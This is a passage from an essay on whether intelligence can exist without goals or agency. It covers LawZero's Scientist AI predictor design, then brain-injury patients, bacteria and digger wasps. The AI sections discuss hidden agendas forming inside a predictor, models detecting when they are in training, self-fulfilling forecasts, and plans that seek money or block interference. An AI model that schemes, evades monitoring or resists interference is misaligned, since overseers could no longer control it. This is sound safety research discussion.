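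Training the inference machine is a separate problem, because most questions don't go from cause to effect. It is fairly easy to state how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but working back from wet grass to rain means considering other causes, such as snow, sleet and sprinklers. Bengio and colleagues would use the world model to generate large numbers of made-up cases and train the inference machine on those, possibly along with real data. They compare this to the board game Go. The rules fit on one page, but strong play takes a large neural network, and the program AlphaGo surpassed human players by training on games generated from the rules. If the comparison holds, the system needs only enough real data to identify good theories, and more computing will keep improving its answers.

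But programmers already knew the rules of Go. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally worked less well when a system had to learn its world model. They also acknowledge that researchers had so far tried their methods only on short theories in particular fields. The network could also miss a good theory. They compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. Giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates would help, but it could still miss theories nobody has thought of yet.

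Limited computing time also affects which theories do well. The equations of quantum physics are short and accurate, but predicting a large molecule's behaviour with them takes too much calculation. The system would therefore come to favour the approximations of chemistry for large molecules and those of biology for whole organisms. This partly answers Boer and Sileno's complaint that compression doesn't determine which errors are acceptable. A finite system accepts the errors that save the most computing on the subjects it trains on, and people choose those subjects.

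Much of the available data is text, and people write false things. The 2026 version of the plan deals with this through a step called contextualisation. Suppose the operator of a dam writes that the dam is safe. The training data would record only that the operator wrote this, with the date and the source. Whether the dam is safe becomes an unobserved variable, one of several possible causes of the statement. If 90% of such dams are safe, and operators describe 99% of safe dams and 80% of unsafe ones as safe, the statement raises the probability that this dam is safe only from 90% to about 92%. A language model trained to continue documents would instead learn what operators tend to write. Bengio and colleagues hope this step will also prevent the system from adopting the goals people express in text, because the system would treat those goals as facts about people that need explaining.

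### How the design limits goals and affordances

The main protection against goals is a restriction on training that the 2026 paper calls consequence-invariance. Nothing in the training process may reward the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. Developers can score it against a fixed dataset, but they can't publish forecasts from ten versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, since that might favour a version whose forecasts helped bring about the events. They can still add what happened to the data for a later training run, treated like any other observation.

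The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan. And almost every question has exactly one correct probability, given the data and the prior weights, so the predictor can't choose an answer for its effects. The exceptions are questions with impossible premises. If someone asks whether a town will flood given that a dam both burst and didn't burst, the probability is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject such questions, along with those whose premises are extremely unlikely.

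The predictor's only affordance is outputting probabilities. Even these can do harm, so a separate program, the scaffold, decides which ones to release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this number, the scaffold has the predictor estimate how likely serious harm is if the user sees it and if the user doesn't. If the estimate is 30% with release and far lower without it, the scaffold withholds the answer.

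The deployed system does have preferences, because the scaffold treats some outcomes as worse than others. The designers put those preferences in code that people can read and try to keep them out of the neural network, which nobody can read in the same way.

The 2026 paper also contains a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. It starts from all the predictors that a random starting point might yield and sorts them by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit, and let C be the most by which training could multiply that share. Then:

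probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If one in a billion predictors were dangerous (R) and training made them at most 1,000 times more common (C), the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. The argument therefore depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a major catastrophe would require many false reassurances that fit together. For example, a plan that needed 30 underestimates of danger, each with an independent 10% chance, would have a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of succeeding. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm.

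The errors of real networks are often not independent. A predictor with one wrong belief about a chemical may underestimate the danger in every question about it, so R could be far larger than this kind of calculation suggests. The paper sets aside misuse, honest mistakes that happen to cause harm, and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. It argues that hidden goals are unlikely under certain assumptions, which still need testing.

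### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero's public statements up to the summer of 2026 include no results from a trained Scientist AI. The organisation started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio said at the time that the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. Canada and Germany have since committed up to $300 million to LawZero. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) described as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

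The publications are mostly theoretical. Besides the 2025 proposal, LawZero's *Research* lists a non-technical overview and one set of experiments on existing language models. In the experiments, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it to identify that sentence. The Llama, Olmo and Qwen models they tested could all do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the two disturbances resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training. This finding is relevant to Scientist AI because its designers want a system with no awareness of its own situation, but the experiments didn't test the design itself.

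The formal safety case followed in the summer of 2026. It lists requirements for contextualisation but no finished procedure, although the rest of the training depends on that step. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), mentions proposed experiments to test the safety case's assumptions. So far, Scientist AI is evidence that researchers can specify a non-agentic intelligence in some detail, but it remains unclear whether the specification would produce one.

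### Whether the idea is coherent

Some critics think that a powerful predictor can't be free of goals, or can't be if anyone uses it. One reason is that people act on predictions, and their actions can change the outcome. Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the published chance is 3%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance really is 3%. If it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate once people have heard them, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give.

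The scoring rule makes this worse, because the expected log loss is 0.19 bits after an announcement of 3% but 0.08 bits after one of 99%. A predictor that chose its announcements to reduce its loss, like the agent with the magnet, would therefore announce 99% and ruin the bank. LawZero gives a similar example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no effect, for example because someone deletes it immediately. That question has a single correct answer, perhaps 4%, but the answer doesn't predict what will happen after publication, which is often what people want to know.

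The 2026 paper's better solution is to treat the announcement as part of the question. The predictor estimates the chance of failure if the announcement is 3%, if it is 99%, and so on. Each of these questions has one correct answer. The scaffold then uses explicit rules, such as a preference for the safer option, to choose among the self-consistent announcements, those that match the estimate made on the assumption that they are announced. Sometimes no announcement is self-consistent. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may keep drivers at home, while a forecast of clear roads brings them all out, so both prove false. In that case the scaffold can choose the announcement closest to being right.

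This seems to answer the objection, as long as training ignores consequences. The predictor still influences the world, as any useful predictor must, but it doesn't select its answers for that influence. The preference for a solvent bank belongs to the people who wrote the scaffold's rules. The drawback is that developers have to give up a normal way of improving a product, which is to release several versions and keep whichever performs best.

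Another worry is that training might unintentionally produce an agent inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory with a hidden agenda is longer than the same theory without it, so it starts with a lower weight. They add that long-term scheming would use computing time the network needs for accurate predictions. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a good model of the world already has to describe people who plan and deceive, and a network might be able to reuse that part of the model with little extra length or computation. The 2026 paper concedes that a network could in principle hold beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations. It relies on the argument that such a network would have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which the training objective penalises. The danger, though, is that training might fail to produce the intended system even if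 such a system is possible.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a different argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Efficient learning requires choosing which data to look at, which calculations to spend time on and which experiments to run. These choices are actions, so the best learners will tend to be agents.

The benefit of choosing which tests to run can be very large. Suppose a drug is harmless up to some dose and harmful above it, and a researcher wants to find the lowest harmful dose out of 1,000. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, she needs at most ten tests. If she tests the doses in random order, she needs about 667 on average, because she has to test both the highest harmless dose and the lowest harmful one.

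Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments matter, but think a predictor can help to choose them. At the start, dose 500 has an even chance of being harmful, so testing it yields one bit of information. Dose 100 has only a 10% chance, so testing it yields 0.469 bits on average, the same as one toss of the biased coin. Ranking the tests takes nothing more than probabilities and a formula. When there are too many possible experiments to list, they propose the following procedure:

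1. Generate a candidate experiment.
2. Pick a theory at random, according to its current weight.
3. Simulate a result that the theory would predict.
4. Calculate how much information the result gives about which theory is true.

After many rounds of this, one network learns to estimate how informative an experiment would be, and another learns to propose experiments with high estimates. People then decide which to run. Choosing calculations works in a similar way. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

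This brings back something like a goal, since the network that proposes experiments favours those that reduce uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a network might propose getting information by tampering with its source, and they would exclude those proposals and check the rest for harm. Branwen's argument therefore shows that a fast learner needs some component that ranks actions. But that component can rank experiments solely by the information they would provide, and it can be separate from the component that understands the results.

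### Whether anyone would leave it as a predictor

Even if a non-agentic intelligence is possible, it may not stay non-agentic for long. Bengio and colleagues describe a simple way to turn one into an agent. A user asks what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, has another program carry out the answer, adds the result to the next question and repeats. The whole arrangement is then an agent, even though the neural network hasn't changed.

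A user could also do this by accident. Someone who only wants a good plan for a large project might get one that includes gaining control of money or preventing interference, because those steps help with almost any project. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans can bring back some of the dangers of agents, even though nobody trained the system with rewards.

The Scientist AI plan would use the guardrail to refuse dangerous requests and would protect the system against theft. Neither measure stops an owner who wants an agent and switches the guardrail off, and under the plan, laws and treaties are also necessary. This is a strong objection to treating Scientist AI as a complete answer to the dangers of AI, but it doesn't show that intelligence without goals is impossible. If turning the predictor into an agent adds a goal and a way of acting, the predictor lacked them beforehand.

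Commercial pressure makes the conversion more likely. Branwen argued that agents would also outcompete tools in the market, because a person has to read a tool's advice before acting on it. A program that recommends share trades is of little use if a rival can buy and sell before anyone has read the recommendation. Bengio and colleagues also write that competition between companies and countries favors more autonomous systems. In an interview reported by Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio conceded that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents, under pressure from the prospect of quick profits and lower costs.

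Drexler's reply that agents add little value looks doubtful in areas like share trading, where people pay mostly for speed. It is more plausible in medical research, where a trial may take months and a few hours of human deliberation hardly matter. Bengio and colleagues put more hope in coordination. They think governments would more easily agree to restrict dangerous agents if a safer system could provide many of the same benefits.

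They also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks what agents propose to do and blocks anything too risky. It wouldn't have to beat agents in the market to be useful this way, and companies that sell agents might pay for it themselves. But Bengio told The Guardian, in remarks that TRT World reported, that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A predictor that costs much more to train than an equally intelligent agent would fall behind the agents it is meant to monitor, so the efficiency of learning without agency matters even if the predictor is only used as a guardrail.

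## Patients who keep their intelligence and lose the ability to act on it

Scientist AI is still a plan, but a brain injury can take away part of a person's agency and leave most of their intelligence. Tests can measure the abilities these patients kept, and relatives can describe what they were like before the injury.

### Patients who wait for a prompt

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Several tiny strokes had damaged the caudate nucleus on both sides of his brain. Over the next seven years he occasionally taught, but only as a routine, and he went to board meetings but never spoke first. In the neurologist's office he sat silent and motionless until he was asked a question, which he usually answered briefly but appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he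 had been thinking about, he always answered that he had been thinking of nothing.

The caudate nucleus belongs to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help people select and start actions. Neurologists call the professor's condition auto-activation deficit, athymhormia or loss of psychic self-activation. Patients can move, and they don't report the sadness that comes with depression. One patient, a 19-year-old woman with carbon monoxide poisoning, spent a whole day on a bench in her village square because her parents had left her there in the morning for a short rest. Another time, she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she stayed in the same place after the shade of her umbrella had moved away from her.

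*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reported three patients with normal intellectual capacities whose inertia lifted when someone stimulated them. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight roughly similar patients, also with preserved intellect. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) reports that patients typically feel their minds are empty when nothing is stimulating them. The condition therefore seems to stop spontaneous thought as well as spontaneous movement. In this respect the patients resemble the predictor in the Scientist AI plan, which answers questions and does nothing between them.

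Patients described as having "normal intellect" can still have lost some abilities. The professor had high intellectual functioning and an intact memory, but did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test. The examiner has a hidden rule, such as sorting by colour, and says only whether each card is in the right place. After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the rule without warning. The professor hadn't found the first rule after 50 cards. Finding a rule from experience is close to the core of intelligence in the learning sense, so it is less clear that he kept his intelligence. He may have been unable to work out the rule, or may not have bothered to try different ones.

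*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* reports that problems with planning and mental control often accompany the condition, but that some patients have the loss of initiative alone. Thinking and initiative can also recover separately. A 58-year-old travelling salesman, whose case the athymhormia paper also recounts, had small strokes in the thalamus, which is connected to the basal ganglia. At first he had trouble with memory, abstract reasoning and starting anything. Over the next twelve months his memory and reasoning recovered, but he still stayed in bed each morning until someone encouraged him to get up, so poor reasoning can't have been the cause.

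### Squeezing for money

Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tested where the process breaks down. They compared thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit with thirteen unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which also disrupts the basal ganglia and often causes apathy. In one task, the researchers told patients how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In the other, patients could win various sums of money, depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat from excitement.

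Both groups adjusted their grip equally well to the instructions, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder when more money was at stake. Healthy people do this too. In *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions*, the sum at stake strongly influenced how hard the 29 participants squeezed. *How the brain translates money into force* found that people squeeze harder for larger sums even when they can't report how much is on offer.

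Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the injury disconnects movement from the evaluation of rewards. The patients changed how hard they squeezed in response to instructions but not rewards. The results rule out some simpler explanations, such as weak hands or a failure to notice the money. The patients' sweating is only indirect evidence that they valued the larger sums, since it might just show that large sums caught their attention.

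A patient known as KD shows that this kind of loss can be reversible. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes him as a formerly outgoing man of 41 who had had strokes in the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. His verbal and performance IQ were normal, but he had lost his job, hadn't applied for unemployment benefit, and spent most of the day waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook.

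In one experiment, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green, and then had to look at a target as soon as possible. The reward was 150 × e^(−t/100) pence, where t is the delay after green in milliseconds. An eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to prepare, so someone who waited for green could win at most about 20p. Someone who guessed when green would appear could win far more, but moving too soon cost 10p. Healthy volunteers made early movements on 42% of trials and won 18p per trial. KD made early movements on 8% and won 14p per trial.

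In another experiment, which had no penalties, a target appeared on the left or right, and only one side paid. Healthy volunteers looked at the paying side 13 milliseconds faster than the other side on average, whereas the money made practically no difference to KD's speed. After a dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into the chemical messenger dopamine, he was 27 milliseconds faster to the paying side. The difference became insignificant when he came off the drug for four weeks, and returned when he took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

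On ropinirole KD won 27p a trial in the traffic-light experiment. More importantly, he became livelier in conversation and found a job. KD is only one patient, and practice probably explains some of his faster eye movements, but it doesn't explain why the effect of money came and went with the drugs. The drugs probably didn't just make him cleverer either, since healthy volunteers did no better on levodopa than on a placebo.

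Milder apathy is common. *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects* gives rates of 40% in Parkinson's disease and 61% after traumatic brain injury, and notes that apathy also varies considerably among healthy people. *Apathy in Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review by Totuk and Şahin (2025), describes apathy as diminished motivation and reduced goal-directed behaviour across several areas of life. It adds that doctors often miss apathy, partly because it overlaps with depression and cognitive impairment. This overlap also makes most apathetic patients poor evidence about whether intelligence and agency can separate. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may lose both at once, so rare patients with small injuries, like KD, are more informative.

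### EVR: knowing and choosing

EVR had plenty of initiative after his injury, but used it badly. He was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumour pressing on both his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, leaving damage to the underside and lower inner surface of the lobes. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published his case in 1985, and *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) retells it.

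Three months after the operation, EVR went back to work. He soon quit to invest in a building partnership with a colleague his firm had dismissed, and lost all his savings. Several later employers fired him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and he remarried and divorced again. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He couldn't buy small items without studying the brands and prices at length, and he refused to throw away five broken television sets.

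Two years after the operation, his verbal IQ was 120, his performance IQ was 108 and his memory score was 140. The average for each is 100, and about nine people in ten have a verbal IQ below 120. These scores make a general loss of intelligence a poor explanation for what happened to him, although he may have lost some, since a successful accountant may well have started higher. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional and suitable for psychotherapy.

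He also did extremely well on the card sorting test that the professor had failed, finding all six rules in 70 cards. The test usually requires ten correct answers in a row for each rule, so the minimum is 60 cards, and he needed only about ten more. In conversation he discussed the economy and complex social issues competently. When an examiner described a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient because the patient had once been forced into cannibalism, EVR answered sensibly that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not to judge them.

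EVR could say what someone ought to do, but he didn't make good choices for himself. Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. On this view, bodily feelings learned from past successes and failures make some options seem attractive and others dangerous before a person has thought them through. Someone without these feelings would have to reason about every option from scratch, which would fit EVR's trouble with small purchases. They may also feel no alarm at a bad investment.

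Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested groups of similar patients with a gambling game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry such large losses that a player loses $250 over ten cards on average. The other two pay $50 a card, but their losses are smaller and the player gains $250 over ten cards on average. Healthy players gradually moved to the safer decks and began to sweat before drawing from the risky ones. Patients with damage like EVR's tended to keep choosing the risky decks and didn't sweat beforehand.

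Other researchers have disputed this explanation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely and found that most who chose well could already say which decks were better, so their good choices didn't have to come from a bodily hunch. A year later, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the risky decks begin with a run of gains, which means players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah moved the losses earlier, patients with this kind of damage did about as well as healthy people.

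This second finding matters for the comparison between intelligence and agency because, if the patients mainly have trouble revising what they have learned from rewards, part of their problem is a failure of learning. EVR adapted quickly each time the rule changed in card sorting, which is evidence against applying this explanation to him too broadly. But he may have been able to revise a rule when an examiner said "wrong" and not when the only sign of a mistake was a shrinking bank balance.

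Group studies also suggest that some patients lose knowledge as well as judgement. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* used tasks such as completing a cartoon strip about a social encounter, and compared the results with those from a standard nonverbal intelligence task. EVR is therefore an unusually clear case of knowing what to do and not doing it, and may not be typical of people with similar injuries.

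### Locked-in syndrome

Bengio and colleagues use locked-in syndrome as their example of missing affordances. This paralysis often results from a stroke in the brainstem, which carries signals from the brain to the body. If the rest of the brain is unharmed, patients can usually still reason, remember and want things. Many can still blink or move their eyes up and down.

Even a simple means of communication restores some ability to act. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby had a stroke in 1995 that left him able to blink only one eye. An assistant read out the alphabet, and he blinked at the letter he wanted. He dictated the book *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) this way.

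The assistant read out the letters from most to least common in French, which saved a lot of time. In English, someone reading from A to Z would say about twelve letters on average for each one the patient chose. Reading in order of frequency, starting with E, T and A, reduces this to between seven and eight, so the patient can write over 50% more in an hour with the same intelligence and determination.

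Electronic devices can do the same for people who find eye movements difficult or tiring. In 2016 Mariska Vansteensel and colleagues described a woman almost entirely paralysed by motor neurone disease. Surgeons placed electrodes on the part of her brain that controls hand movements, and she selected letters on a screen by trying to move her hand. She managed about two letters a minute, so a request of 60 letters would take half an hour, but she could make it at home without a researcher present.

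A device can only help someone who tries to use it, so it would probably do little for the professor. The conditions therefore affect different parts of agency:

| Condition | What mostly remains | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-activation deficit | Intellect, movement, a bodily response to rewards | Starting to act without a prompt |
| EVR's frontal damage | Test intelligence, movement, initiative | Choosing actions that serve his own interests |
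| Locked-in syndrome | Intellect, goals, initiative | Having actions available |

Bengio and colleagues would put the first two failures under goal-directedness, but the patients suggest that a person can prefer an outcome without acting to bring it about. Some patients with auto-activation deficit seem to recognize that a larger reward is better and still don't exert themselves to get it, whereas EVR put a good deal of effort into the wrong things.

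### What the tests leave out

In an intelligence test, the examiner sets the problem, explains what counts as a solution and says when to start. A patient who can't begin anything unprompted, or can't decide what is worth doing, may therefore score normally. EVR gave good answers about other people's dilemmas, but there too the examiner had already picked out the problem and the relevant facts. In his own life, he had to notice for himself that a business partner was unreliable.

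This undermines the evidence to the extent that planning is part of intelligence. If intelligence includes organising one's own affairs over months, EVR lost some of it and the tests did not detect the loss, but if it means learning and predicting, he seems to have kept most of it. Under either definition, his high scores show only that he could reason well once someone had given him a problem.

Some researchers have tried to measure what people do without being prompted. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* placed people with a form of frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front of the brain, in a room with their favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. They explored the room on their own initiative less than healthy people would be expected to. A measure like this usefully complements an IQ test, but dementia affects too many abilities to attribute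 this result to a loss of initiative alone.

Another limitation is that most of these patients had decades of ordinary life before their injuries. The professor built his expertise while he was still curious and ambitious. His case shows that intelligence can outlast initiative, but not whether it could have developed without initiative. The argument that efficient learning requires choosing what to look at depends on the answer to that second question.

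Loring and Meador describe two people injured much earlier in life than EVR, a woman who was run over by a vehicle at 15 months and a man who had a frontal tumour removed at three months. As adults, neither could keep a job, and both stole and assaulted people. Unlike EVR, they couldn't give the right answers to social questions, presumably because they had never learned them. Being poor agents may have kept them from learning, but the woman already failed to respond normally to punishment at the age of three, so the damage may instead have impaired her social learning directly.

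KD's results also suggest that someone with little interest in rewards may learn less from them. During their first session with the traffic lights, healthy volunteers increased their early movements from about 31% to 45% of trials, presumably because they learned that guessing paid. KD stayed at 7 or 8%. An hour after his first dose of levodopa, he went from 14% to 43% within one session. Before he took the drug, he may have failed to notice that guessing paid, or noticed and not cared. We can't tell which from his eye movements, and only the first would be a failure of intelligence in the sense of the ability to learn.

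Few of the patients had lost all their goals. One of Laplane's first patients with auto-activation deficit felt he absolutely had to keep counting until he reached a multiple of nine. The professor made himself get up because he thought he ought to. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* notes that people who have lost their drive often still talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but can't get started.

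Even extensive brain damage can leave simple goals in place. In *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues describe PG, a woman whose encephalitis had destroyed much of the front of her brain on both sides. She alternated between apathy and impulsiveness. Her appetite had increased, and eating and playing games were the only activities they saw her start on her own.

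## Bacteria and wasps: pursuing goals with little intelligence

PG still looked for food despite her extensive brain damage. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* looks for food and has no nerve cells. If the bacterium is an agent, then agency can exist with almost no intelligence. This is the reverse of Solomonoff's predictor, which is intelligent but has no goals.

### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

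*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several thin filaments, each driven by a motor. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward for about a second, which biologists call a run. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a more or less random direction.

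The cell can't steer towards food, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and that its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. One run each way takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back. It therefore gets 10 micrometres closer every 2.5 seconds, an average of 4 micrometres a second, or a fifth of its swimming speed.

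This only works if the cell has some record of what the concentration was a moment ago. The mechanism is roughly as follows:

1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind food molecules, such as the amino acid aspartate. Empty receptors keep an enzyme inside the cell active.
2. The active enzyme modifies a small protein, which drifts to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. More enzyme activity therefore means more tumbles.
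3. When food molecules bind to the receptors, the enzyme becomes less active and the run continues.
4. Other enzymes slowly add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. The tags raise the activity again until it is back to normal.

In a simplified model, the activity is a = m − c, where c is the effect of the food and m is the effect of the methyl groups. The cell changes m at a rate of k(a* − a), where a* is the normal activity. If a* is 1 and c is 5, m settles at 6. If c then rises to 5.5, the activity drops to 0.5 and the cell tumbles less, but over the next few seconds m climbs to 6.5 and the activity returns to 1. A constant concentration, high or low, therefore has no lasting effect on the activity. The methyl groups record the recent past, and the activity depends on how the present differs from that record. Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg found in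 1986 that the cell compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it.

There is little evidence that a cell gets better at this with practice. In effect, it predicts that whatever has been improving will keep improving, but that rule came from natural selection, and the cell only supplies the latest readings. Its intelligence in the learning sense is therefore close to zero, though perhaps not zero. Smith's claim that all agents are intelligent holds only if a memory of a few seconds is enough to count as intelligence.

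### Agency or only regulation

The bacterium easily passes the test for goal-directedness that Bengio and colleagues proposed, because it ends up where food is plentiful and starts moving toward food again if someone moves it. But a thermostat also returns a room to the same temperature after someone opens a window, and most people would call that regulation rather than goal pursuit.

Another reason for doubt is that the bacterium doesn't exactly pursue food. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use, and that mutants unable to digest a sugar still swim towards it. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, since people enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and nobody concludes that people don't pursue food. But it does show that the mechanism responds to a sign of food and can't correct itself when the sign is wrong.

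Arguments for agency in bacteria often start from the fact that living things maintain themselves. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the most widely used account of this kind. On this account, an agent must produce its own boundary, its need to survive must make some states better or worse for it, and it must actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. *E. coli* builds its own membrane, dies without food and drives its own motors. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because a factory made it and its owner chose the temperature. This seems to me a good reason to treat the two differently, although Adler's result complicates it. The bacterium has a stake in finding food, but its swimming mechanism works the same way when the chemical is useless to the bacterium.

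A more demanding tradition, from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, ties agency to acting for reasons. For Davidson, a reason combines a belief with something like a desire. A man walks to the fridge because he wants milk and believes it is there. If he stops wanting milk, he can use the same belief to tell someone else where it is. The bacterium's record of past concentrations only changes how often it tumbles, so it is hard to call that record a belief. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) also requires a moment of conscious decision and responsibility. These requirements would exclude babies and probably most animals, which suggests they describe moral agency rather than the pursuit of goals in general. Other philosophers don't require intentions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) illustrates their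 view with a robot that carries out complex tasks in a room without anything like a person's beliefs about the room.

One can also define agency as the ability to make plans and act on them, in which case it grows with intelligence almost by definition, and a bacterium has practically none. The two go together across everything we know of, from rocks to people, but rocks have neither, and including enough of them would produce a correlation between almost any two abilities that only living things have. The relation is looser among people. EVR, for example, had high test scores but made disastrous decisions.

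Kagan, Earp and colleagues try to avoid these disputes by looking at how a system processes information (*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, 2025). Some systems react without memory, and others have a memory but process it by a fixed rule. Only systems in the highest class change the rule itself through their own activity, which Kagan and colleagues consider necessary for agency, but not sufficient. They exclude thermostats but don't require an agent to learn, because they distinguish learning from this kind of adaptation.

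*E. coli* seems to qualify, because its enzyme activity changes how its receptors respond later. But one could equally call the methyl groups a memory and the equation for changing them the fixed rule, which would put the bacterium in the middle class. Both readings also fit Kagan and colleagues' own example, an electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity to keep its average activity near a target, because its equations don't change either. Their measure therefore still depends on which part of a system we call the rule.

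### The Sphex wasp

A story about the digger wasp Sphex makes insects look almost as mechanical as thermostats. The engineer Dean Wooldridge published the best-known version in 1963. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check that all is well. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In one case this happened forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Daniel Dennett used the story for decades, most prominently in his work on free will.

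*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the observation to the French naturalist Henri Fabre. Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also described a second colony where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on another species. Their wasp broke the routine after four repetitions on two days and after seven on another. The book that Wooldridge probably used mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result.

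In the largest test Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the routine, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner found that some digger wasps need to go inside to turn round, so the visit serves a purpose for them too. He also watched a wasp on a steep slope lose her caterpillar six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle, dragged it above the hole and held it with her legs while she turned.

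Digger wasps can also remember things for much longer than bacteria. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends studied a species that looks after several nests at once. He replaced some nests with plaster ones so he could change the number of caterpillars inside. After one inspection, a wasp adjusted how many caterpillars she brought for the rest of the day, and sometimes the next day too.

Wasps are therefore a poor example of agency with almost no intelligence. Even if the popular story were accurate, it would mainly show that a lack of intelligence can limit agency, because a wasp that repeated the inspection forever would never feed her young. The bacterium is a better example, although it can do far less.

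### The claim that cognition exists for action

Some researchers think these simple cases show that all minds are for guiding action. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out the enactive view, which holds that cognition is something an organism does as it acts in its surroundings. Lyon and Keijzer, in *The Human Stain*, similarly reject the idea that natural cognition resembles what a digital computer does. If cognition is always a way of guiding action, intelligence without agency is impossible, and Solomonoff's predictor is only a calculation.

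Some biological evidence supports this. A young sea squirt swims until it settles on a rock, where it breaks down much of its nervous system, presumably because it no longer needs to find its way. The adult keeps a small cluster of nerve cells. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to reach for surfaces and avoid drops normally. The passive ones didn't until they had moved freely for a couple of days.

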